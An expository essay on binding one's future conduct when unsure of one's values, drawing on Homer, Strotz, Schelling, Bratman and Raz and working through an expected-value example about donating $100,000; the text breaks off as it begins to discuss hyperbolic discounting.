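# Binding your future conduct when you are unsure what you value

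## Binding yourself when you are unsure what you value

People often settle how they will act years from now by signing contracts, putting money into trusts, taking vows, or asking friends to hold them to a resolution. Economists and philosophers call this precommitment: a person, institution, or other agent acts now to remove some of its later options, make them less attractive, or settle in advance how it will choose. Most of the theory concerns agents who know what they want and fear that they will fail to do it. The problem is harder when an agent does not yet know what it wants, or expects to want something else by the time the commitment takes effect.

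The standard example of precommitment comes from Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*, which Samuel Butler translated into English prose (1900). Ulysses, the Greek Odysseus, has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has warned him about them and said he may listen so long as nobody else on board does. So he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs by frowning at them, and two of the men add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, they untie him.

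Ulysses knows, both before and after he passes the island, that he wants to hear the Sirens' song and still get home. Only his conduct in between is in doubt, and he has good information about how it will go wrong. The crew therefore don't need to weigh his pleas, because his earlier order serves his aims better than anything he is likely to ask for during the song.

Suppose Ulysses had set out without knowing whether he wanted to reach Ithaca. The ropes would still keep him from giving in to the Sirens, but they would also stop him from acting on a discovery about what he wanted. The crew would have some reason to listen to his pleas, since he might have finally worked out where he wanted to go rather than been bewitched. He would also have had trouble ordering them to hold the course whatever he said, because that order is good only if the course is right.

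### Ways of not knowing

People can be unsure what they value in quite different ways. Sometimes a person has values that he has not discovered. The online essay *Value uncertainty*, which classifies people's doubts about their own and other people's values, gives the example of Alan, who avoids refried beans because they look like sewage but would change his mind if he ate any. Other values are harder to discover. A student who leaves her work to the last night may like the stress, or she may give too much weight to the present, and her behaviour fits both explanations. *Value uncertainty* compares this to fitting a curve to data that several curves would fit.

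In other cases a person's values are not yet settled, so she cannot discover them by looking inward. A school-leaver might hesitate between nursing and law when she would come to love whichever she took up. She can ask herself for months which she really prefers and get no answer, because the preference will come from years of doing the work. This may be common. According to *Value uncertainty*, people do not have a specific, neat and lasting set of values, and the best they can hope to find is the nearest equivalent.

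The school-leaver's position differs from plain conflict between values, though the two are easy to confuse. The essay's example of conflict is Dana, who cares about producing as much welfare as possible and also about respecting people's rights absolutely. She may spend a long time trying to find out which is her true value, when she has both. More self-knowledge will not help her much. She needs some way of deciding how much weight to give each value.

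Other people know what they value today but expect it to change. People nearing the end of life tend to care more about time with good friends and family and less about keeping up a large network. A forty-year-old who has read about this pattern can predict the same shift in herself while being sure of what she values now.

A method that helps in one of these situations may be useless in another. Alan can taste the beans, but the school-leaver has no comparable test, and the forty-year-old needs a forecast more than introspection. When discussing commitment, it is convenient to reserve "value uncertainty" for not knowing what one values, or what one would value after full reflection, and to treat expected change separately, though many people face both at once.

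### Learning and drift

A change of values may be welcome. Betty, another character in *Value uncertainty*, does not care about the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their neurology and behaviour. She would then be learning something about what she values. But people's values also shift because they have absorbed misinformation, because attractive or high-status people behave in a certain way, or because their hormone levels have changed. Such a change counts as value drift if the agent would now reject it. A good commitment would prevent value drift while still allowing learning like Betty's.

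The economist Thomas Schelling drew a closely related distinction in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), using the example of a hotel room. Normally, if he knows he will want to watch the late film, he asks for a room with a television, because his present preference about the evening is whatever he expects to prefer then. In the other case, he is just as sure he will want to watch the film, but he asks for a room without a television because he expects values that he "deprecates" to take over and wants to frustrate them. He predicts the same desire in both cases, so predicting a desire is not enough to decide whether to bind oneself against it.

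The philosopher Bruno Verbeek, in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), describes a case that makes the distinction harder to draw. Mark is eleven and finds girls disgusting. He has seen slightly older boys become infatuated with them, and he expects the same to happen to him. Verbeek compares him with a modern Ulysses who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses wants to go home to dinner, but he foresees that he will prefer the bar when his friends call out to him. Both expect their preferences to reverse while they can still reason properly. Yet Verbeek holds that Ulysses has reason to decide in advance and Mark does not. Ulysses suspects that he will misjudge the merits of beer and dinner when he reaches the bar. Mark has no such reason to distrust his later judgment, because what is good for a boy of eleven need not be good for one of sixteen.

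Mark's case is a problem for the definition of drift, because at eleven he would reject the change, yet it would be odd to call growing up a corruption of his values. Presumably, a person's rejection of a change should count only if it is based on how the change comes about (drink, flattery, fatigue, bad information), not just on distaste for the result. That helps with Mark's case but leaves many others open, because people seldom know in advance what will change their values.

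Learning and drift can feel the same to the person whose preferences are changing. In both, she has a new preference, reasons for it, and a feeling that the old preference was naive. Homer's Sirens, for example, promise that the listener will leave "not only charmed, but wiser", because they know all that happened at Troy and all that is going to happen in the world. Ulysses can discount this invitation to learn because Circe has told him what to expect and because he has a fixed aim to test it against. Someone who is unsure of her values has no such aim, and a real discovery about what matters would also make her feel wiser.

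Asking the person afterwards doesn't help much either. Schelling begins his lectures with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab, whose leg the whale has severed, begs his men not to let the blacksmith burn the stump. They hold him down, and he bears them no grudge later. Ahab regains his earlier outlook, as Ulysses does once the singing stops, so both can thank the people who ignored their pleas. But a person whose values have drifted for good will approve of her new values, just as she would if she had changed them by learning something, so we can't use her approval to tell which happened.

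The earlier self is not impartial either. Schelling remarks that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the view of the self who would rather stay in bed. People disagree about whether an earlier self has any right to bind a later one, and even those who think it does still have to tell whether a change in values comes from learning or from drift.

### Strotz, Schelling and the reason people do not bind themselves more

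The modern theory of precommitment goes back to two economists writing in the mid-1950s. One of them, Robert Strotz, showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that a person who plans his spending over the coming years will generally not keep to the plan if he is free to revise it, even if everything turns out as he expected. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan he judges best today is no longer the one he would choose when the time comes.

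The cause, in Strotz's model, is the way people discount the future. At date $\tau$ the person values a whole course of consumption $C$ as

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the utility of consumption at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far $t$ lies from the present. As the present moves forward, the weights move with it. Say that somebody gives a weight of 1 to the current year, 0.6 to the next and 0.5 to the one after. In 1956 she counts 1957 as 1.2 times as important as 1958 (0.6 divided by 0.5). When 1957 arrives the ratio is 1 to 0.6, or about 1.67, and she spends more that year than she had planned. Strotz proved that plans survive re-examination only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$, that is, if the person discounts at a constant rate. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, each year counts 1.25 times as much as the next, whichever year she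 happens to be looking from.

According to Strotz, someone who foresees the inconsistency can "precommit", either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. If he cannot do that, he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz found precommitment common in everyday life, for instance in Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest. He took his own salary in twelve instalments, although he could have taken it in nine and earned interest on the difference.

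Schelling came to the same idea through negotiation, where people bind themselves in order to influence somebody else. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer does better because he has made some of his own options worse. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the commitment holds only if the third party refuses to waive it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that the idea had come to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory,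 not the book itself. By 1993 he was applying it to self-management.

Both the saver and the house-buyer are sure what they value. The weights the saver gives to different years have shifted as time passed, but she hasn't discovered anything new about what is worth having. Decision theorists have since studied deeper changes as well. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* discusses models of how preferences change and how a person can choose rationally when her own preferences might change.

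Strotz left risk and uncertainty out of his mathematics, but he used them to explain why people do not precommit more often. He thought people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up for a wider range of choice later. This reasoning underlies the main opposing view, that an agent unsure of its values should wait, learn and decide when it knows more. The expected gain from being able to choose later, with more knowledge, is called option value.

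Waiting has an obvious danger, which is that the person who finally decides may have drifted. Three devices promise to reduce the danger without giving up everything that later knowledge could bring:

- An abstract plan fixes an aim or a procedure and leaves the particular acts to be filled in later.
- A priority rule tells the agent to follow the plan even when its judgement at the time favours something else.
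- A delegate is a person, institution or system to whom the agent gives the power to carry out or interpret the plan.

Ulysses relies on a priority rule (tie me tighter if I beg) and on delegates (the crew). He does not need an abstract plan because he can name the course he wants. An agent that cannot name its course has to write down something vaguer, and somebody then has to decide what it requires.

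### Ana's $100,000

One way to compare these approaches is by expected value, the average score of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that has a 30% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $3.

Suppose Ana has $100,000 to use in ten years, and she wants it to go to the cause she would value on reflection, but she doesn't know which cause that is. She gives a probability of 60% to health and 40% to nature. These are degrees of belief about a single right answer, so Ana is in Alan's position, not Dana's. The scores for the whole sum are as follows.

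| What Ana would value on reflection | Money goes to health | Money goes to nature | Ana spends it on herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (60%) | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Nature (40%) | 20 | 100 | 0 |

By the end of the ten years, Ana will have learned which cause is right. There is also a 25% chance that by then she will have drifted and will want to spend the money on herself. That chance is the same whichever cause is right. If she drifts, she will still know which cause is right but will no longer care about it.

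The scores reflect what Ana would value on reflection, not how pleased she will be in ten years. If she had drifted, she would surely rate a new kitchen above 0. The example also simplifies by treating what Ana learns and whether she drifts as separate facts, each with its own probability. In real life, if Ana came to want the kitchen, she might sincerely believe that she had learned something, even if she had only drifted.

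## Writing a plan that fixes the aim and leaves the details open

Ana does not know whether she would value health or nature on reflection, but she knows she would put a new kitchen below both. She can therefore rule out the kitchen today without deciding between health and nature. The same goes for any option that comes last under every value she thinks she might have.

The basic case for an abstract plan is that each detail in a plan is one more thing that can turn out wrong. If Ana promises the money to a particular malaria clinic, she will regret the promise if she finds that she values nature, if the clinic closes, or if somebody discovers a cheaper way to prevent malaria. If she promises only to give the money away, very little that she could learn would make her regret it. But this promise protects her less, since she could keep it and still give the money away badly.

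### Unfinished plans

Nearly all plans are unfinished when people adopt them. The philosopher Michael Bratman puts these partial plans at the centre of his account of human action in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017). Someone who decides in March to spend August in Norway has settled where she will be, though she may not have thought about ferries. The decision already gives her a problem to solve (how to get there) and rules out attending a wedding in Spain on 10 August, and it will guide what she does when August comes.

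According to a review of his collected essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman thinks a rational planner may start with a sketchy plan but must eventually fill it in with smaller plans that work and that she can carry out together. He also thinks she needs a special reason to abandon the whole plan.

Plans also have levels, so a person can change a detail and keep the larger plan. Bratman's example is a student who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps her plan to earn a law degree. He thinks that if she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, staying with criminal law would be mere stubbornness. Bratman also counts general policies as plans, including policies about how much weight to give a consideration when deliberating. Dana, who cares about both welfare and rights, could adopt a policy of never treating a rights violation as minor,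 and decide each particular case when it arises.

In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman explains that partial plans are useful because we have limited resources and need to organise our lives over time and with other people. He is not writing about people who don't know what they value, but a plan with a gap works in much the same way whether the planner lacked the time or the self-knowledge to fill it.

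In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, the logician Olivier Roy puts part of Bratman's theory into mathematical form. He treats an intention as a set of outcomes, any one of which would satisfy it. The intentions in a plan must have at least one outcome in common, and the outcomes they all share make up the plan's most precise aim. A plan is incomplete if that aim contains more than one outcome. Ana's intention not to spend the money on herself leaves two outcomes, health and nature, so her plan is incomplete. If she later decides on health, only one outcome is left.

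Roy then uses the aim as a filter. The agent discards every option that has less than some probability $p$ of an outcome within the aim, and chooses among the rest by its ordinary preferences. If $p$ is 0, the plan rules out nothing. If $p$ is 0.9, Ana cannot put her fund into a venture with a one-in-five chance of losing everything, but she can still choose between two safe bonds. The strictness of the filter doesn't depend on the breadth of the aim, so Ana can leave her aim broad and still hold herself to it strictly.

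### Committing to a result instead of to acts

A plan can even leave every act open, as long as it fixes where the acts must lead. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) studies artificial agents that make promises to one another before they know which acts will turn out best. An agent commits to being in a certain state at a deadline, with at least a stated probability, whatever its environment turns out to be like. It can take any route to that state and change course as it learns.

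The simplest example from Zhang and colleagues has two places, A and B. The agent starts at A and has promised to be there at the end. At each step it can move to the other place, which earns nothing, or stay put and do one of two jobs. The first job pays a known amount, 2 at A and 3 at B. The second pays 1, 3 or 5 at A and 0, 2 or 4 at B, and the agent can find out which only by trying it. Zhang and colleagues scored each way of planning by its maximum regret, which is the largest possible gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned, while still keeping its promise, if it had known the pay from the start.

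Over thirteen steps, an agent that follows a list of acts written in advance has a maximum regret of 22, compared with 5 for an agent that can keep revising its acts. The second agent tries the unknown job at A, moves to B, tries the unknown job there, settles into whichever job paid best, and makes sure to be at A for the deadline. In the worst case, the unknown jobs pay 1 and 0, and its regret is 5. Over seven steps, its maximum regret is still 5, while the fixed list's is 10. In this example, the longer the plan runs, the more an agent loses by specifying its acts at the start.

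A promise about results can be awkward to keep when luck is involved. Suppose the agent has promised an 80% chance of reaching some state, but after one unlucky step no new plan can offer 80%. Zhang and colleagues have the agent hold itself to whatever chance its original plan would have had from that point. Ana could use the same rule. If a crash halves her fund in year eight, she can no longer give $100,000, but she still owes what the plan would have delivered after the crash, which is about $50,000.

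Like Alan, who can taste the beans, the agent in these experiments can measure its payoff exactly. Its payoff for a given job never changes, and there is no doubt about which result it has promised. Ana has no such measure, and her values may change. She would most like to promise that the right cause will get the money, but she cannot yet say which cause that is. She can promise that one of the two will have it by the end of year ten.

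### Four versions of Ana's plan

Ana could write her plan at any of four levels, from a named act to a procedure for deciding.

| Level | Ana's plan | What she leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Named act | "In ten years I will give the $100,000 to health." | Nothing |
| Conditional instruction | "I will volunteer for both causes for five years. If I have put in more hours for health, I will give the money to health, and otherwise to nature." | Which condition holds |
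| Choice within a category | "I will give the money to health or nature, whichever I then judge right." | The judgement between the two |
| Procedure | "I will spend a year studying the question and give to whatever I would endorse at the end of it." | The judgement and the list of candidates |

With no plan, she scores 75 on average. She has a 75% chance of not drifting, in which case she gives to the right cause and scores 100. If she drifts, she buys the kitchen and scores 0.

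The plan that names the act does worse than that, scoring 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. Its score is the same whether or not she drifts, because it commits her to the same act whatever she learns. Naming the act would beat having no plan only if her chance of drifting were above 32%.

How well the conditional instruction works depends on how reliable a sign Ana has chosen. If the sign points to the right cause with probability $q$, the plan scores $20 + 80q$, so a sign that is right 80% of the time gives 84. Ana does better with such a plan than with none if the sign is right more than about 69% of the time. One advantage is that nobody needs to consult a drifted Ana, since her hours are already on record. But she has to know today what would count as evidence about her values, and she might have spent more hours on one cause only because its office was closer to her flat. The school-leaver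 choosing between nursing and law could not write a useful instruction of this kind.

With the choice within a category, an undrifted Ana picks the right cause and scores 100. What a drifted Ana does depends on how far she obeys, and what would make her obey at all is a separate problem. Suppose she keeps to the part of the plan that other people can check, which is that the money goes to health or nature. Nobody can check what she privately judges right, and she no longer cares, so she picks at random. Half the time she scores 100 and half the time 20, for an average of 60. The whole plan then scores

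$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 60 = 75 + 15 = 90.$$

Even if Ana always picked the wrong cause out of spite, the score would fall only to 80, which is still better than having no plan.

The procedure is harder to score. It serves an undrifted Ana perfectly, because she can follow her studies wherever they lead. A drifted Ana may finish her year of study still wanting the kitchen and sincerely endorse it, in which case the plan has done nothing. Since she already knows which cause is right, more study would tell her little. If the year restored her old values with probability $r$, the procedure would score $75 + 25r$, so $r$ would have to be 60% to match the category's score of 90.

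### How wide to draw the category

So far Ana has been right that the answer is health or nature. But suppose that an undrifted Ana has a chance $m$ of discovering that she values some third cause, such as preventing wars, and that her plan excludes it. With no plan she would give to that cause and score 100. Under the plan she has to choose between health and nature, and each now scores 20. She loses 80 points, with a probability of $0.75m$, so the plan scores

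$$90 - 0.75 \times 80m = 90 - 60m.$$

Ana would score 75 without a plan, so having no plan is better once $m$ exceeds 25%. This counts the loss only in cases where she has not drifted. If a third cause could equally be the right one when she has drifted, and she would miss it then too, the threshold falls to about 21%.

The threshold depends heavily on the risk of drift. If Ana had a 10% chance of drifting, the plan would be a mistake if the chance $m$ that she had overlooked a cause were above about 8%. With a 50% chance of drifting, she should keep the plan unless $m$ were above 75%. So a person with a steady character who has only just begun to think about causes has little reason to bind herself, even to a choice between two causes.

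Ana can also deal with an overlooked cause by making the list longer. Suppose she allows herself ten causes, of which one is right and the others score 20 each. A drifted Ana who picks at random then scores 28 on average, so the plan scores 82. If the third cause is on the list, she loses nothing by discovering it. The list of ten therefore beats the list of two when $m$ is above roughly 13%. As the list grows, the score falls towards 80 but never drops to 75, so it seems Ana should always adopt some plan, as long as it is vague enough.

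That conclusion assumes that Ana picks at random if her values have drifted. She may well not care which of two causes gets the money. But if she can choose from several thousand registered charities, she may notice that they include her tennis club, which needs a new clubhouse. If giving to the club is no better than spending the money on herself, she scores 0, and the plan is worth the same as no plan.

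### Room for excuses

The tennis club illustrates a general complaint that abstract aims leave people room to rationalise. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and imagines him deciding to stay and then changing his mind. Throughout, the young man might be keeping to a higher-level plan to give due regard to duties of loyalty. If both staying and leaving fit that plan, it gives him little protection against a change of mood.

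There is good evidence that detail helps people do what they intend. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish goal intentions, which state only the end a person wants, from implementation intentions, which specify when, where and how she will act on it. "I want to learn about conservation" is a goal intention. "If I sit down on the morning train, then I will open the conservation report" is an implementation intention, or if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 independent tests with over 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans raised success in reaching goals by 0.65 standard deviations ($d = 0.65$). If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. They also found support for the explanation that the situation named in the plan comes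 to mind more easily and triggers the response more automatically.

A much larger 2024 meta-analysis of 642 independent tests found effects on thoughts, feelings and behaviour between $d = 0.27$ and $d = 0.66$. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to pursue the goal.

These experiments measure how well people carry out an aim, not whether it was the right aim. If an if-then plan got Ana to give to health on schedule, she would count as a success even if she valued nature instead. The result about motivation is also discouraging for anyone hoping to use if-then plans against drift. Once Ana has drifted, she is no longer motivated to pursue the goal, so she is probably among the people such a plan would help least.

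The evidence is better suited to the other half of Ana's problem, getting herself to find out what she values. She can leave the cause open and be specific about how she will investigate it. For example, she might decide that if it is the first Saturday of the year, then she will read one report from each cause and write down which she would fund. The larger meta-analysis includes if-then plans that specify a way of thinking instead of an outward act. There is also some evidence that people who make an if-then plan to deliberate thoroughly adjust their decisions more when new information arrives.

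Ana can deal with the tennis club by defining the category clearly enough for a stranger to apply it. She could write "a charity from which neither I nor my family benefit", which would exclude the clubhouse but leave the choice between health and nature open. She won't foresee every loophole, and somebody will have to interpret her wording, which is one reason to involve a trusted party.

The harm from excuses is also limited. If a drifted Ana has a chance $l$ of finding a loophole in the two-cause plan, the plan scores $90 - 15l - 60m$. Even if she is certain to find one, she loses only the 15 points the plan had gained over having no plan. A missed cause is more serious because it can leave her worse off than having no plan. But the two losses add up, so with an even chance of a loophole, the plan stops being worthwhile once $m$ passes 12.5%, half the earlier figure.

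### When reflection has more than one answer

Ana's table assumes that there is one cause she would value on reflection. This assumption belongs to idealizing subjectivism, the view that a thing is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her, who knows more and reasons better, would value it. The view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without appealing to a standard outside them. For example, Betty is wrong about octopuses because a better-informed Betty would care about them.

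It is hard to say which process of reflection should count, though. If Ana starts by learning all the relevant facts, the order in which she learns them may matter. A month on a children's ward might affect her differently if she had already read about extinctions, even though she would know the same facts in the end. Even all the facts would not be enough to determine how she should weigh a child's life against a species.

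Ana may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, so telling her to reflect in whatever way she currently trusts may not help. It would also treat her present opinions about reflection as the only ones she could not get wrong, and it is hard to see why they should have that status. Choosing the process she would approve of after reflecting is circular, and far too many processes would pass that test. People who have gone through a cult's training usually approve of it, just as people whose values have drifted approve of their new ones.

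If none of these answers works, at some point Ana will have to choose what to value instead of finding it out. Horne (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Too many cooks*. He imagines an agent called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, friendship and so on, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her ideal selves might include a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker, and even an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. Either a single ideal Greenie can appreciate all these lives and finds them equally good, in which case she has no advice to give, or there are several ideal Greenies who disagree and may be horrified by one another.

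Horne considers several ways to break the tie. One is to follow the ideal self closest to the actual Greenie. But the closest self might be the one that keeps the most of her values or the one that keeps her strongest values, and these could be different selves. Resemblance to her is also a strange qualification, since the reason for idealising was that she is ill-informed and muddled. Another way is to let the ideal selves vote. Horne suspects that a suitable voting rule exists and would probably eliminate the terrorist, but he objects that real people could hardly ever work out the result and might feel no inclination to obey it if they did.

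He ends up with a form of trusteeship, in which a person should do what would be wanted by the ideal self she would entrust her life to if she could survey them all. She can choose freely among these ideal selves because by that stage they are all fully informed and coherent.

All this is a problem for the most abstract version of Ana's plan. "Whatever I would endorse after a year of study" may describe several different causes, depending on what she reads first and whom she talks to. She can partly fix this by specifying the year in advance, including the reading list and the date on which she must decide. Her choices will be somewhat arbitrary, which would be worrying if they were meant to define the truth about her values. But she only needs a process that she would rather rely on than her present guess, and an arbitrary reading list can meet that standard.

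The plan to choose within a category suffers less, because her possible selves need only agree on what to exclude. Quite possibly, some of the Anas who might emerge from reflection would choose health and others nature, while hardly any would choose the kitchen. Greenie's case shows that we shouldn't assume even this much agreement. Horne doubts that every ideal self must keep all of a person's present values, since a large gain on some might make up for the loss of another. After very careful reflection, Ana might decide that she had been neglecting herself.

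Horne points out that a person's ideal selves change once she has committed herself, because they are now idealised versions of someone who has made that commitment and invested in it. If Ana, like the school-leaver, would come to value whichever cause she took up, she would have no reason to leave the cause open. Promising the money to health today would score 100, with or without drift, and waiting to find out which cause was right would only waste years she could have spent growing into one. But she would have to be confident that this was true of her, because the same promise scores 68 if there is a right answer to discover.

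## Rules that rank the plan above later judgement

Ana's plan to give to health or nature scores 90 only if she keeps to it after she has drifted. Ulysses had ropes and a crew to hold him to his plan, but if Ana has only written hers in a notebook, nobody will stop her from buying the kitchen. Her only protection is a priority rule, an instruction to herself to put the plan above her later judgement.

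Suppose a drifted Ana breaks this rule with probability $b$. She scores 0 if she breaks it and 60 on average if she keeps it, so the plan as a whole scores

$$75 + 0.25 \times 60(1-b) = 75 + 15(1-b).$$

With $b = 0.4$ the score is 84, so a rule that she keeps only six times in ten is still worth having. A broken rule, like a loophole, takes away at most the 15 points that the plan had gained.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

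The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that promises, orders and decisions provide an exclusionary reason, which Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as a reason not to act for certain other reasons. This differs from the natural view of a plan as one more reason to weigh, in which Ana compares her reason to want the kitchen with her reason to do what she planned and acts on the stronger.

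Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. On the day, the person who promised is a bit tired, and a neighbour invites her to a delicious brunch. These are good reasons to skip the lunch, and the promise does not weaken them, but she should not break her promise because of them. But if an elderly relative urgently needs help, she may well be right to miss the lunch, because the promise did not exclude reasons of that kind. Raz used the term "protected reason" for the combination of an ordinary reason to do something (here, that she promised) and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against it.

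Competing considerations still matter. Heuer describes a parent who has promised to choose a school purely on the child's interests. If the best school is far away and expensive, the fees and the commute are still real burdens, and if it is cheap and nearby, the parent has been lucky. The parent may think about the fees but must not reject the better school because of them.

This would suit Ana well. She could give the money away even while admitting that the kitchen would be lovely and that she has no answer to the case for it. She could also choose which reasons to exclude. If she excludes reasons about her own comfort but keeps those about the merits of health and nature, she can go on learning about the two causes without reconsidering the kitchen.

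It is less clear whether a person can give herself such a reason just by making a decision. Raz thought she could, and he also applied the idea to intentions and vows. Moore finds this implausible. He argues that deciding to do something does not change the reasons for and against doing it. On his view, it makes sense to stick to an earlier decision only when we were better placed to judge at the time, deciding again would be more trouble than it was worth, or other people have relied on us. A decision is then a bit like a weather forecast, which is evidence about whether to have a picnic but does not make the picnic any better or worse.

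On Moore's reading, Ana's notebook is poor evidence about whether to choose health or nature, because she will know more in ten years. It is much better evidence that the kitchen should come last. But a drifted Ana already knows which cause is right and has stopped caring, so more evidence is no use to her. If a plan is only evidence, it works on people whose judgement has slipped and does little for people whose motives have changed. (Whether she would be rational to obey it anyway is a separate dispute.)

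### Three strengths of priority

An absolute priority rule requires following the plan whatever happens. A rule with a threshold requires following it unless that would do a stated amount of harm. A third kind of rule gives the plan extra weight, so an alternative has to look better by a certain margin to replace it. Ana might write any of these in her notebook. Suppose that in year nine she finds a convincing argument for spending the money on preventing wars, or that her brother suddenly needs an expensive operation.

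| Priority | Ana's rule | A strong argument for preventing wars | Her brother's operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Health or nature, whatever happens." | She keeps to the plan, even if she cannot answer the argument | She keeps to the plan |
| Absolute up to a threshold of harm | "Health or nature, unless somebody close to me would be in serious danger." | She keeps to the plan | She pays for the operation |
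| Extra weight | "Health or nature, unless something else looks better by more than 30 points." | She switches if she thinks the gap is over 30 | She pays if she thinks the gap is over 30 |

Extra weight is the only one of these rules that lets an argument win simply by being strong, which is good for learning. If preventing wars really is the right cause, it scores 100 against 20, and the gap of 80 easily clears a margin of 30. But the rule uses the gap as Ana sees it at the time, and drift changes how she sees it. Once she has drifted, she may think the kitchen is better than either charity by 80 points too. A margin of 30 would stop her acting on a passing whim, but not on a thorough change of heart. A margin of 90 would stop her switching to the kitchen, but it would also stop her acting on a discovery that preventing wars is the right cause.

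The threshold rule is less exposed to this because Ana has to answer a narrower question. Even if she is biased about whether a kitchen is worth more than a hospital ward, she can see that nobody will be in danger without a kitchen. The drawback is that the rule always blocks a better cause, however good the argument for it. She could widen the exception to cover harm to strangers, but then almost any cause would qualify, since people die in wars too.

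Raz's exclusionary reasons don't fit neatly into any row of the table. The relative justifies breaking the lunch promise because the promise never excluded that sort of reason, but even a superb brunch would not. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* defends a more permissive view, on which weighty enough reasons can defeat a legitimate authority's directive even when the directive excludes them. If promises worked the same way, a good enough brunch would justify breaking the lunch promise.

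*The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* doubts that exclusion is separate from weight. It argues that examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, and that exclusion in any weaker sense looks just like weight. The lunch promise seems to count against this view, since no single weight would explain why the promise yields to the relative's modest need but not to a much larger pleasure. A sceptic could answer that we give needs more weight than pleasures, and then the two accounts may well recommend the same acts. The practical difference for Ana is that to apply an exclusion she only has to recognise that something is a kitchen, whereas to apply a weight she must judge how much better the kitchen is.

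### Mary, Jane and the bright line

According to the philosopher Richard Holton, people hold to such rules by forming resolutions, each of which combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. His example is a man who resolves to run every day, wakes up in a warm bed on Saturday, and gets up without reconsidering. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the worry that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first, so the man could presumably change his mind about whether to reconsider, too.

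Not deliberating is sometimes easy, which may help. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* compares resolving to jumping off a diving board, where a person decides to stop deliberating and just jumps. But that takes a second or two, whereas Ana has to avoid deliberating about the kitchen for ten years while still deliberating a good deal about everything else.

Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, adds two difficulties. First, the runner can't sensibly resolve to run no matter what, because he might injure his ankle or have been up all night with sick children, and he can't list every such exception in advance. He therefore has to leave some room to reconsider, but when he is still in bed he can't always tell a good reason from an excuse. Second, he can break his resolution without reconsidering it. If a twenty-minute jog counts as a run on a busy day, he may decide that three times round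 the block counts too. Schwenkler describes a morning when he had decided to finish a section of a paper by noon. He fetched coffee, answered emails, read a chapter of a new book and reformatted his bibliography, and he ended up with one paragraph and a footnote. He never changed his mind about writing, so a rule against changing it would not have helped.

Bright lines remove much of this slack. They are rules so simple that a person can tell at a glance whether she has broken them. Mary and Jane, for example, both enjoy meat but object to paying for factory farming. Neither thinks eating meat is wrong in itself. Mary therefore judges each meal on its merits, while Jane eats no animal products.

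Mary goes out to dinner with a friend. To judge the menu, she needs to know who supplies the restaurant, how they treat their animals, how much of her money would reach them, and whether her order would affect what the restaurant buys next month. The waiter won't know, so she has the mushrooms. Then her friend offers her the rest of his steak. Eating it could do harm even though he has already ordered it, because he might order larger portions in future if he expects her to help, and her friends might stop looking for vegan food for her. She hasn't decided by the end of the meal. Jane, who follows a rule against eating animal products, only has to ask whether a dish contains meat, eggs or dairy.

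Judging each dish is tiring, and Mary may eventually decide that the value is not worth the effort. Her information is also bad, partly because the people who have it want to sell her the food. Bright lines are most useful where good exceptions are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tempting dishes are harmless and that Mary judges any dish correctly 90% of the time. She will approve 9 of the harmless dishes and 9 of the 90 harmful ones, so half the meat she eats will be meat she meant to avoid. Jane misses the 10 harmless dishes but eats none of the harmful ones. If half the dishes were harmless, Mary would approve 45 of them and only 5 harmful ones, and Jane's rule would look needlessly strict.

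Those figures assume that Mary's judgement stays as good as it was at the start. It may get worse, because each dish she considers makes her dwell on how much she would enjoy it, and each one she approves sets a precedent for the next. This risk is probably the best argument for Jane's rule.

But Jane knows what she is protecting. If she were wrong about animals, a stricter rule would only make her act on that mistake more consistently. Ana can make a strict rule that puts the kitchen last, because she is confident it belongs there, but she should not make one that ranks health against nature.

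### Why one exception can bring down a rule

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a theory of why precedents matter so much. It starts from hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, a reward $A$ at a delay of $D$ steps is worth

$$\frac{A}{1+D}.$$

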